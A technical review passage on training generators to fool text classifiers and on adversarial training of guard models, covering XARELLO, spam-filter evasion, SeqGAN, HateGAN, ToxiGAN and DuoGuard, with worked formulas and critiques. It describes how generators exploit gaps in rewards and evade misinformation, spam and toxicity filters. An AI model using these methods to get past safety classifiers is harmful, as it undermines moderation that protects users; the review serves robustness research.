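V is the fall in the score of the correct class, k scales it and α caps it. The factor δ is 1 if the rewrite meets every constraint and 0 if it breaks any of them, so a rewrite that breaks a constraint earns nothing, however well it fools the classifier. The constraints are:

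- A second model puts the probability that the rewrite contradicts the original below 0.2.
- The cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors is at least 0.8.
- A third model gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.5 of being acceptable English.
- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The rewrite doesn't add a linking phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end.

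The last two were added because, in early experiments, the generator cut reviews down to a couple of words or softened them by adding a "nonetheless".

The two rewards have different weaknesses. The table illustrates them with three possible rewrites of "The soup was bland and the service slow", which the classifier scores 0.94 for "negative". The scores and mutual implications are invented, and the last column leaves out the scaling and the cap.

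| Rewrite | Score for "negative" | Mutual implication | TPRL's reward | Reward with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup had no taste and the waiters took ages | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The soup was tasty and the service quick | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0 |
| There was soup, and there was service | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Both rewards are higher for the faithful rewrite than for the contradiction. The third rewrite leaves out the criticism but contradicts nothing. If its sentence vector is similar enough to pass, it gets the highest reward under the constraints, even though the classifier correctly stops labeling it negative. The omission lowers its mutual implication score, because the original implies the rewrite but not the reverse. TPRL still gives it 0.70, more than the 0.53 for a faithful rewrite that scores 0.90 for "negative" and has a mutual implication of 0.95.

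Roth and colleagues trained a T5 paraphraser with REINFORCE, a baseline for each text and a penalty for drifting from the original paraphraser. For every text in the test set, it wrote 48 versions, and the attack counted as a success if at least one fooled the classifier and met the constraints. All the attacks in the table had to meet the same ones:

| Attack | Film reviews: success (queries) | Financial news: success (queries) |
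|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% (48) | 11.3% (48) |
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| Strongest word-replacement search | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

The trained paraphraser almost matches the strongest search with a small fraction of the queries, and on average 20 to 28 of its 48 versions work. But the 48 queries don't include those used in training. Results also varied a lot between training runs, and these come from the best of three, chosen on separate validation data.

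In a small human evaluation on financial news, 59% of the trained paraphraser's adversarial texts kept the correct label, compared with 50% for the strongest search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. Multiplying these percentages by the attack success rates gives roughly 52% for the trained paraphraser and 11% for the untrained one. By this measure, training made the attack about five times as effective, compared with eight times by success rate alone.

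A rewrite can expose a classifier's error even when it changes the correct label. In a further test, on the TREC question types, the classifier correctly labelled "Where does one find Rider College?" as asking for a location. The paraphraser changed "Where" to "How", so the question arguably asked for directions or an explanation instead. The classifier then labelled it "abbreviation", which is wrong for both versions.

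### XARELLO

In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) train a program called XARELLO to choose edits instead of writing whole sentences. It replaces one token at a time, with 20 candidates from BERT for each position, and estimates in advance how much each replacement will help fool the classifier. It targets classifiers that detect misinformation, propaganda and similar content.

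The reward for an edit is how far it moves the classifier's score towards the wrong label, or 1 if the label flips. Suppose a false claim scores 0.90 for "misleading". An edit that lowers the score to 0.75 earns 0.15, one that then raises it to 0.80 earns −0.05, and one that changes the label earns 1. Each edit gets its own reward, whereas TPRL gives one reward for the entire sentence.

XARELLO learns by Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the program can expect if it makes edit a in text s and then continues with the best edits it knows. After each edit, the program moves the estimate towards

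reward + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the edited text and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. An edit that achieves little by itself can therefore still get a high value if it makes the next one effective.

On a fact-checking task with a BERT classifier, XARELLO succeeded on 99.5% of texts with an average of 7.4 queries each. BERT-ATTACK, an older search method that also takes replacements from a language model, succeeded on 77.0% with 146.7 queries. Without its training phase, XARELLO succeeded on 86.2% with 74.1 queries, so much of its advantage comes from what it learned about this classifier.

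The figure of 7.4 queries per text excludes training. XARELLO was trained on 3,200 texts in each of 20 rounds, with five attempts per text and up to five edits per attempt. At one query per edit, that is between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. It uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK, so it would have to attack between about 2,300 and 11,500 texts to make up for the queries used in training. That could suit an organisation that posts constantly on one platform, if the platform doesn't update its classifier in the meantime.

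XARELLO did much worse on long news articles, where it fooled BERT on 58.3% of texts, compared with 96.5% for BERT-ATTACK. An article that fills the 512-token window offers over 10,000 possible edits at each step, and five edits per attempt were rarely enough to change the label during training. XARELLO did better against a larger classifier, Google's 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma, than against BERT, as judged by a combined measure of success and similarity to the original text.

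Przybyła and colleagues measured similarity automatically and then read 67 of the successful propaganda texts. Many edits replaced parts of words and produced non-words, some close enough to the original spelling that a reader might miss them. Others swapped an emotive word for a bland one such as "new" or "big". Loaded language is one thing that makes a sentence propaganda, so some of these sentences may no longer deserve the label.

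### When the reward leaves a gap

An early attempt to train a generator against a classifier shows how badly this can go. Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, wanted to rewrite spam emails so that a filter would accept them. The reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability of "not spam" and the similarity between the vectors of the two messages. (In a generative adversarial network, a discriminator that supplies the reward also keeps learning, but this filter stayed fixed.)

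The filter was a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order. Its training data came from the energy company Enron, so words typical of Enron's internal emails counted strongly as "not spam". The generator began to produce meaningless strings of these words. With a weight of 0.8 on fooling the filter and 0.2 on similarity to the original, a string that the filter fully accepts earns 0.8 even if its similarity is zero, while a perfect copy that the filter rejects earns only 0.2. With equal weights, the two would tie at 0.5.

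The more sensible rewrites rarely worked. In one example, the probability of "not spam" rose from 0.00008 to 0.002, a 25-fold increase but still far below the threshold of 0.5. Wong therefore also trained the generator on only the 171 messages that the filter was least sure were spam. One rewrite then raised the probability from 0.008 to 0.984, but its text was largely incoherent.

Every training run ended in mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few outputs whatever the input. Within one to four passes through the data, the outputs were repeated, almost meaningless words. REINFORCE makes this more likely because it trains the generator only on sentences the generator samples. Once a few outputs have most of the probability, the generator hardly ever samples anything else, so it can't learn that other sentences would get a higher reward.

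Guo and colleagues used soft Q-learning instead, because they wanted training to be more stable and efficient when the reward comes only at the end of a sentence. Soft Q-learning adds the entropy of the generator's word choices to the reward, which encourages the generator to spread probability across more words. This entropy is separate from the classifier's. In the ideal solution, a sentence's probability is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so a sentence whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Without the entropy term, the ideal generator would write only the sentence with the highest reward.

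The target was a classifier that decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise). Without seeing any premise, the generator had to write a hypothesis that the classifier would accept for as many premises as possible. The reward combined the classifier's probability of "follows" with a measure of fluency and a penalty for repeated words.

The soft Q-learning generator found a sentence that the classifier accepted for 97.4% of the test premises. The sentence means roughly that a person with a long hyphenated name is that name. A comparison generator trained by policy gradient ended up producing only a few outputs, including a two-word fragment that the classifier accepted for 90.5% of premises. Soft Q-learning produced more varied sentences, but built them around the same name.

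The 97.4% shows a serious weakness in the classifier. By the usual rules of this task, a statement about a named person doesn't follow from a premise about something else, so the classifier's answer hardly depended on the premise. One could defend that answer for the sentence, which is close to a tautology, because in strict logic a tautology follows from anything. The defence doesn't apply to the fragment, which makes no claim that could follow from a premise. However, the 97.4% is a share of premises, measured for one sentence that a program selected because it worked. The classifier may still be right about most sentences that people write.

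The result also exposes a gap in the reward. The hypothesis did not have to relate to the premise, so a sentence with an odd name and no real content could legitimately earn the reward. A gap in the reward can also let the generator earn just as much from outputs that reveal nothing about the classifier, such as a rewritten review that really has become positive.

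## Training a generator and a discriminator against each other

Wong's spam filter stayed fixed during training, so the generator could keep earning rewards with the same meaningless strings of Enron words. Those strings would have stopped earning rewards if the filter had kept learning which messages came from the generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network, the discriminator, keeps learning to tell the generator's output from real data while the generator learns to fool it.

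### The best possible discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and tested it on images. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D computes the probability that an image x is real. Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates increase and the generator's updates reduce:

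min_G max_D E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term averages over real images, and the second averages over generated ones. The program alternates between one or more updates of the discriminator and one update of the generator.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator follows from a short calculation. If x has probability p_data(x) among the real examples and p_gen(x) among the generated ones, it contributes

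p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x))

This is highest where its derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means p_data(x) / D(x) = p_gen(x) / (1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Suppose a sentence makes up 3% of real restaurant reviews. If the generator writes it 1% of the time, the best discriminator gives it a 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75 probability of being real. That probability falls to 0.5 if the generator writes it 3% of the time, and to 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10 if the generator writes it 27% of the time.

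Inserting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the real and generated distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the real distribution, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, with an entropy of 1 bit. The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every update, but real networks meet neither condition.

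The generator is rewarded for pushing the discriminator's output towards 1, not for making the discriminator uncertain. The output settles at 1/2 only because the discriminator keeps learning too.

Early in training, the discriminator easily rejects the generator's poor output, so log(1 − D) is nearly flat. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's logit has size D, which is 0.01 for an image that the discriminator gives a 1% chance of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise log D instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same image.

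### Real or generated, toxic or benign

The discriminator's 1/2 means that it cannot tell where a text came from. A toxicity classifier may still be certain about the same text, as these invented scores show:

| Generated text | Discriminator: "real" | Target classifier: "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Thank you for the lovely soup | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| You absolute walnut | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Walnut the of absolute | 0.02 | 0.50 |

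A GAN on its own isn't an attack on the target classifier. If the generator reproduced the real distribution perfectly, the classifier would make errors on generated texts exactly as often as on real ones. To find more errors, a system also needs a signal from the target classifier and some way to keep the intended label. One that looked for realistic texts on which the classifier is undecided could use the reward

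r(x) = D(x) + λ · H(x)

where H is the entropy of the target classifier's prediction and λ its weight. To look for confident errors, it would replace H with the probability of the wrong label. (If the opponent is a guard model that itself keeps learning to detect harmful texts, the game becomes a form of adversarial training.)

### SeqGAN

The discriminator's gradient can't pass through sampled words, so *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained a text generator with REINFORCE, using the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text was real as the reward.

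Their discriminator can only judge complete texts, so a single reward doesn't show which words were good choices. SeqGAN estimates the value of each word by having the generator finish the text N times and averaging the results:

Q(word) = (1/N) Σ_n D(completed text n)

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was". If the discriminator scores three completions after "bland" at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and three after "purple" at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the average scores give "bland" a value of 0.70 and "purple" a value of 0.20, so the update favours "bland". With ten completions per word, the discriminator has to score 191 texts for one 20-word sentence, ten for each of the first 19 words plus the finished sentence.

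Before adversarial training starts, the generator learns to predict the next word in real texts, and the discriminator learns to tell real texts from the generator's first outputs. The program then trains the two models in turn, using equal numbers of real and newly generated texts for the discriminator.

Yu and colleagues reported that SeqGAN clearly outperformed ordinary next-word training on poems, speeches and music, and on artificial sequences produced by another network with random weights. The artificial test is useful because the exact probability of every sequence is known. However, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that it gives good scores to a generator that writes likely sequences, even if it writes the same one every time.

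On this test, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and an ordinary language model scored 9.40. Reducing the language model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. At a temperature of 0.001 it scored 4.58, even though a model at a temperature this low almost always writes the same sequence.

Caccia and colleagues then compared the models at many temperatures, measuring the quality and diversity of their texts. At any given diversity, the ordinary language model's texts were at least as good as the GANs', and usually better. This held even though the researchers tried 300 combinations of settings for the GAN they built, six times as many as for the language model. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found ordinary training best when it measured quality and diversity together.

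### Why the output narrows

Most of the official GAN implementations that Caccia and colleagues examined were prone to extreme mode collapse. One cause is that the discriminator scores each text separately, so until its next update, a convincing sentence gets the same score however many times the generator repeats it.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the generator can collapse, repeating the same output, if it trains for too long between updates of the discriminator. A discriminator that keeps up can correct this, because it should give a score of only about 0.03 (0.03 / 1.03) to a sentence that makes up 3% of real reviews and all of the generated ones. But the generator may then switch to repeating another sentence.

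Maximising the average reward also favours outputs that are already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified generator that chooses among whole outputs. For outputs i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, the ratio of the probabilities changes during training by

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

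where a_i is the reward of output i minus the average reward. Suppose that two good sentences have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and earn a reward of 1, and a bad one has a probability of 0.3 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.7, so both good sentences have an advantage of 0.3. The formula gives 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, and the more common of the two gains on the other although they are equally good.

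Sinha and colleagues' formula doesn't fully support their conclusion that collapse is unavoidable whatever the rewards. If all three sentences earned the same reward, every advantage would be 0 and the ratios would not change, apart from chance effects of sampling. The formula also assumes that the generator maximises only the average reward. Adding the entropy of the generator's choices to the objective, as soft Q-learning does, changes the solution. In a GAN, the rewards also change whenever the discriminator learns, so the formula applies only between the discriminator's updates.

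Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often its output appears among the samples. In an artificial task with several equally good solutions, this made the program find all of them instead of one. The remedy would do little for text without a way to group similar sentences, because two sentences that differ by one word count as different outputs.

Other work on text GANs points to further causes:

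- According to *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), part of the Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises texts unlike any in the training data, which makes safe sentences attractive.
- *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text* (2018) describes generators that repeat short fragments because the discriminator rates them highly. If the discriminator is much stronger than the generator, every text earns almost nothing and learning nearly stops.
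- *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) warns that giving the network information about the category or subject of a text can make the collapse worse.

The loss of variety may be partial. *MaskGAN* (2018) learns by filling in missing words. In one test, 88.2% of the four-word sequences in its generated texts were unique, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary language model, and no two complete texts were the same. Measures that rate each text separately do not detect even a severe collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in language models trained with rewards, where the reward can rise and each answer can look good while the answers become more alike.

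### HateGAN

Most posts in hate-speech datasets are harmless, so classifiers see few examples of hate. Cao and Lee (2020), in *HateGAN*, used a version of SeqGAN to write more. They combined four collections of tweets to train the generator, and added a toxicity scorer to the reward:

r(x) = D(x) + σ · toxicity(x)

The weight σ determines how much the toxicity score counts. A separate network, trained on about 160,000 comments, produces the score and stays fixed while the generator and discriminator train. Cao and Lee used only its scores for general toxicity and identity attacks.

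This reward favours texts that the scorer rates as toxic with high confidence. With σ = 1, a text with scores of 0.5 for "real" and 0.5 for toxicity gets 1.0, and a slightly less realistic one with 0.4 and 0.95 gets 1.35. HateGAN therefore tends to generate obvious hate speech, which a classifier similar to the scorer would already detect.

Cao and Lee added the generated tweets to the training data of three kinds of classifier and tested them on two datasets. For comparison, they also tried upsampling, which balances the classes by using the rare ones more often in training. The table shows F1 for the hateful class, out of 100:

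| Dataset and classifier | Original data | With HateGAN | With upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not, LSTM | 48.2 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Hateful or not, CNN | 48.2 | 52.4 | 56.2 |
| Hateful or not, CNN-LSTM | 49.0 | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| Hateful, offensive or neither, LSTM | 34.8 | 37.0 | 41.0 |
| Hateful, offensive or neither, CNN | 35.2 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Hateful, offensive or neither, CNN-LSTM | 25.2 | 37.2 | 38.8 |

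HateGAN raised F1 by an average of 5 points, as the paper's abstract reports, but 12 of the 30 points gained across the six cases come from the last row. Upsampling, which needs no generator, gave a higher F1 for hate in all six cases.

HateGAN's overall F1 across all classes was 1 to 2 points higher than upsampling's. Upsampling found more of the hateful tweets but raised more false alarms, so a platform that wants to avoid false alarms might prefer HateGAN. Cao and Lee labelled every generated tweet as hateful and checked the quality by looking at a few examples, so it is unknown how many of the labels were right.

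### Adding the target classifier

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) combined a discriminator with a signal from the classifier they wanted to fool. Their generator is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a text into a short vector z, and its decoder rebuilds the text from z and a chosen class such as "positive". Training keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so the decoder can later generate new text from a randomly drawn z.

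The training combines three losses:

L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σ_k L_disc,k

L_VAE measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds its texts and how closely the vectors follow the normal distribution. L_adv, which is weighted by φ, is −log p(wrong class) according to the target classifier, which stays fixed. The last term comes from a separate discriminator for each class. The discriminator for "positive", for example, compares the generated positive reviews with real ones.

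Ren and colleagues had full access to the target classifier and used its gradients. Because gradients can't pass through sampled words, they replaced each word during training with a weighted mixture of word vectors (Gumbel-Softmax), which can change smoothly. This avoids REINFORCE but requires more access to the classifier than its score alone.

The test used film reviews, with a small neural network as the target classifier. The attack success rate in the table is the share of 50,000 generated texts that the classifier put in the wrong class. People checked 100 texts for validity. A text is valid if a reader puts it in the intended class but the classifier doesn't.

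| Reviews | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Short | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| Long | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| Long | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator could get a "positive" review classified as negative by adding words such as "bad", which made the review negative for readers too. Such a review doesn't resemble real positive reviews, so the discriminator for that class penalises it. Adding discriminators raised validity about fivefold and barely lowered the success rate, which is the clearest evidence that a discriminator can help an attack.

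L_adv keeps falling as the probability of the wrong class approaches 1, so the system produces texts that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence. In one example, rewriting a negative review changed the classifier's output from 0.98 for "negative" to 0.94 for "positive". The autoencoder without the adversarial loss produced more neutral texts, which the classifier labeled less confidently, and fooled it only 10% to 20% of the time.

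Retraining the classifier on generated texts raised its accuracy on new generated texts from 0 to over 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed stable. Since the same generator produced the training and test texts, the classifier may have learned to recognise that generator's style.

### ToxiGAN

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) also addresses the shortage of toxic training examples. Large language models could write these examples, but developers train the models to refuse. ToxiGAN therefore uses a language model only to write harmless texts, and smaller generators to write the toxic ones.

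Each of a dataset's K toxic classes has its own generator, which is first trained on real texts from that class. The generators share one BERT-based discriminator with K + 2 outputs: one for each toxic class, one for neutral texts and one for fakes. For Reddit comments sorted into "initiating hate", "responding with hate" and "no hate", K is 2, so the discriminator has four outputs.

The neutral texts come from a small version of Llama 3.2. Its prompts contain real neutral examples. To select them, the program repeatedly discards the examples that the discriminator scores as least neutral, until about 100 are left. The generated texts serve as anchors that the toxic generators are trained to move away from.

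The generators learn through REINFORCE, with a different objective in alternate rounds:

1. **Toxicity step (odd rounds).** The program turns the generated text and the neutral texts into vectors and minimises the text's cosine similarity to the closest neutral one.
2. **Authenticity step (even rounds).** It minimises 1 − D_i, where D_i is the discriminator's probability that the text is a real example of toxic class i.

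After each round, the discriminator learns from real texts, new toxic fakes and new neutral texts. The paper describes a separate output for neutral texts, but its formula for the discriminator's loss counts them as "fake" and has no term that trains the neutral output. The program presumably does train that output, since it is needed to select neutral examples.

Neither the toxicity step nor the authenticity step is enough alone. Suppose the closest neutral text is "The soup was warm". "Your soup ruined my week" might have a similarity of 0.55 to it, and "Bicycle moonlight of seventeen" only 0.05. The nonsense scores higher on the toxicity step because that step measures distance from neutral texts, not toxicity. The authenticity step should correct this, since the nonsense doesn't look like a real insult.

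Li and colleagues alternate the steps instead of combining the two losses in a weighted sum, because the sizes of the losses change during training and one could outweigh the other. They also argue that a sum of conflicting rewards has a higher variance, which makes learning less stable. But their formula implies the opposite, because conflicting rewards have a negative covariance, which reduces the variance of the sum. Their experiments don't compare alternating with a weighted sum, so they don't show whether alternating is better.

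ToxiGAN's generators are trained on two signals, similarity to neutral texts and the discriminator's probability for a toxic class. The training uses neither entropy nor a target classifier. The authenticity step favors texts for which D_i is close to 1, so it steers the generators away from texts that the discriminator classifies with high uncertainty.

### What ToxiGAN's texts add

Li and colleagues tested whether the generated texts improve classifiers. They used four datasets:

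- tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither
- chat messages from Discord, a service popular with gamers, in seven classes such as stereotypes, slander and irony
- posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, in five classes, mostly by the target of the hate
- the Reddit comments

They kept half of each training set and filled the gap with toxic texts from one of several methods. The table gives F1 for the toxic classes (out of 100), averaged over the four datasets and five training runs:

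| Source of the added toxic texts | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Real texts, repeated | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Real texts, translated into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, shown five real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| All the original toxic texts | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN has the best average of all the synthetic methods, with gains of 2.7 and 2.0 points over training without added texts. It came first on the Discord and Reddit data with both classifiers. On the racist and sexist tweets, back-translation beat it with BERT (73.4 against 72.2), and GPT-4o beat it with RoBERTa (73.4 against 72.8). In another test on these tweets, ToxiGAN also raised the F1 score, averaged over all classes, of two newer classifiers: ModernBERT by 1.2 points and DeBERTa-v3 by 1.6.

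On those tweets, ten of the eleven synthetic methods beat the original texts when the classifier was BERT, even though the original texts should be an upper limit. Differences of a point or two may therefore be due to something other than the quality of the texts, and the paper doesn't report how much the five runs varied.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system. Without the language model, ToxiGAN reduces to an older network, SentiGAN.

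| Version | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Without the neutral texts (SentiGAN) | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| With neutral texts, without the toxicity step | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Full ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |

Adding the older network's texts improved results by only 0.3 and 0.6 points, so most of ToxiGAN's advantage depends on the language model's neutral texts, either as training data for the discriminator or as anchors.

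The paper says these anchors reduce mode collapse. Its evidence is smoother training curves and a plot of the texts' vectors, but it includes no measure of diversity, such as a count of repeated phrases. A generator could satisfy the toxicity step with one sentence unlike any neutral text.

An automatic scorer rated ToxiGAN's texts about as toxic as the real ones or more so, but the study includes no human evaluation of the labels. The printed example is barely coherent. Li and colleagues argue that such fragments resemble real online abuse more than a language model's tidy sentences do. That may make them useful for training, but if readers can't understand a text, a classifier's error on it reveals little about robustness. The F1 scores also don't show whether the retrained classifiers are harder to fool, because they come from ordinary posts.

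### Whether such networks are still worth training

ToxiGAN beat Mistral-7B, which needed only a prompt with five examples, by 1.2 points with BERT and 0.5 with RoBERTa. On the Twitter and Gab posts, however, Mistral beat ToxiGAN by 2.6 points with RoBERTa. GPT-4o did worse on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to avoid writing toxic text. That problem is specific to models that refuse, and an openly available model that follows examples avoids much of it. Mistral-7B is a small model from an earlier generation, so a stronger one might close the gap.

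ToxiGAN took 12.8 hours to train and then wrote 16,000 texts in about a minute. Mistral needed no training but took 8.8 hours to write the same number. By these figures, ToxiGAN becomes faster after about 23,000 texts, if the classes stay the same. For smaller sets, or for kinds of abuse that change quickly, prompting an open language model with real examples is simpler and performs almost as well on these benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' result suggests keeping the older systems' separate discriminator for each class, because something still has to stop an attack on a classifier from changing the meaning of the text.

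## Retraining the classifier on generated attacks

ToxiGAN adds training texts to improve a classifier's results on ordinary posts. Adversarial training aims instead to make the classifier harder to fool. A program trains the classifier on texts made to fool it, then attacks the retrained classifier and repeats the process.

### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training minimises the classifier's average loss on a collection of texts. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

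min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} −log p_θ(y | x′) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, y is the correct label of the text x, and A(x) is the set of rewrites of x that keep this label. Suppose "You absolute walnut" is labeled toxic and has three such rewrites, which the classifier scores 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05 for "toxic". With natural logarithms, their losses are 0.22, 1.20 and 3.00. The inner maximum is the third rewrite's loss, so training changes the weights to raise that rewrite's score. A different rewrite may then have the highest loss, so the program has to search again.

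No program can search every possible rewrite. In practice, researchers approximate the objective with a loop:

1. **Generate.** A generator writes texts that aim to fool the current classifier.
2. **Check labels.** People or another model confirm that each text still has its intended label.
3. **Retrain.** The classifier learns from the new texts, usually mixed with the old ones.
4. **Attack again.** The generator looks for errors in the new classifier.

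Uncertainty can be used in the first step, as part of the generator's reward, or just before the third, when the program chooses which texts to keep. The objective itself doesn't favour uncertain texts, since a toxic text with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, far below the 3.00 of the confident error. Many systems use neither uncertainty nor the size of the loss, and keep the texts that the classifier gets wrong.

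### Why apparent errors attract wrong labels

A few wrong labels do little harm in ordinary training, but the loop concentrates them because it selects texts whose labels disagree with the classifier. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 texts from toxic examples and each inherits the label "toxic", but 100 of them are harmless. A classifier that is right 90% of the time misses 90 of the 900 toxic texts. It also correctly labels 90 of the 100 harmless texts "benign", but the program counts these as errors because they contradict the inherited label. Wrong labels therefore make up 10% of the generated texts but 50% of the 180 texts selected for training.

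The share of selected texts with wrong labels grows as the classifier improves. At 95% accuracy, the same 1,000 texts yield 45 real errors and 95 false ones, so 68% of the selected texts are mislabeled. Checking labels before selection greatly reduces this share. If a filter removes 80 of the 100 harmless texts and no toxic ones, the classifier with 90% accuracy produces 90 real errors and 18 false ones, so only 17% of the selected texts are mislabeled.

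### A guard model and a generator as opponents

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, treat the loop as a game between two players. One is DuoGuard, a guard model with 0.5 billion parameters. The other is a language model with 8 billion parameters that rarely refuses requests. It takes a labelled text (the seed) and writes a new one of the same kind in English, French, German or Spanish. The two players train on one objective:

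min_θ max_φ E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β · KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the classifier's loss on a generated text x̃. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on how far the generator p_φ moves from its original version p_ref. Each player's best reply to the other has an exact form. For a fixed classifier, the best generator is

p_φ(x̃ | x, y) ∝ p_ref(x̃ | x, y) · p_θ(y | x̃)^(−1/β)

If the original generator writes two rewrites equally often, and the classifier gives their correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the best generator with β = 1 writes them 25% and 75% of the time. For a fixed generator, the best classifier is

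p_θ(y | x̃) = Σ_x ρ(x, y) p_φ(x̃ | x, y) / Σ_y′ Σ_x ρ(x, y′) p_φ(x̃ | x, y′)

where ρ is the distribution of the seeds. If the generator produces a text three times as often from toxic seeds as from safe ones, the best classifier scores it 0.75 for "toxic". The formula takes every label from the seed, so any mistake in those labels passes straight into the classifier.

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing alone. They also prove that the alternating updates converge to it. The proof assumes that:

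- the set of possible texts is finite
- the classifier always gives the correct label at least some minimum probability γ
- the generator produces every possible text with at least some minimum probability α
- each player finds its exact best reply
- β is large enough

How large β must be follows from the paper's own condition, in which δ is a lower bound on a sum that normalises the generator's probabilities:

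4 / (δ · β · α · γ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1

With N possible texts, α can be at most 1/N, because the probabilities add up to 1. With two labels, γ can be at most 1/2. Together, these limits mean the condition can hold only if β is more than 8N. For a language with just 1,000 possible texts, β would have to exceed 8,000, and the best generator would write the two rewrites above 49.997% and 50.003% of the time. The proof therefore covers a game in which the generator barely attacks. The experiments used a β of 0.01, where the formula puts practically all the probability on the second rewrite. Training may still converge at that value, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

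Even at the equilibrium, the classifier would be the best response only to a generator that is penalized for departing from its original style, and a person trying to get past the guard model faces no such penalty.

### How the two-player training works in practice

The practical version replaces the loss with a simple test of right or wrong. The generator writes eight versions of each seed, and the current classifier labels them. The program then forms pairs of a text that the classifier got wrong (x_w) and one that it got right (x_l), and trains the generator by direct preference optimization (DPO). In its standard form, DPO minimises

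−log σ( β log [p_φ(x_w) / p_ref(x_w)] − β log [p_φ(x_l) / p_ref(x_l)] )

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The loss falls as the generator becomes more likely to write the misclassified text and less likely to write the other, compared with the original generator. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic texts that score 0.49 and 0.01 both count as wrong, and DPO treats them alike. The theory would give them very different rewards, 0.71 and 4.61.

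The original generator checks labels by rating how harmful each text is from 1 to 5. The program keeps texts from harmful seeds if they score at least 3 and texts from safe seeds if they score at most 2. It also drops refusals and texts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. A text that fools the classifier but fails the rating can serve as the rejected half of a pair, which teaches the generator not to fool the classifier by changing whether the text is harmful. The rater and the generator started as the same model, so they may make the same mistakes about what is harmful.

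The program adds only the misclassified texts to the training data and trains a new classifier from scratch. These are the F1 scores in English, out of 100, beside those of a guard model from Meta that is 16 times as large:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard (0.5B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
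| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard's averages in the other three languages were between about 72 and 74, which is strong for such a small model but uneven. The seed data included the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which helps on those two tests. On the other four, DuoGuard leads by an average of 9 points, but without RTP-LX it would be slightly behind. It did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model mistakes harmless requests for dangerous ones.

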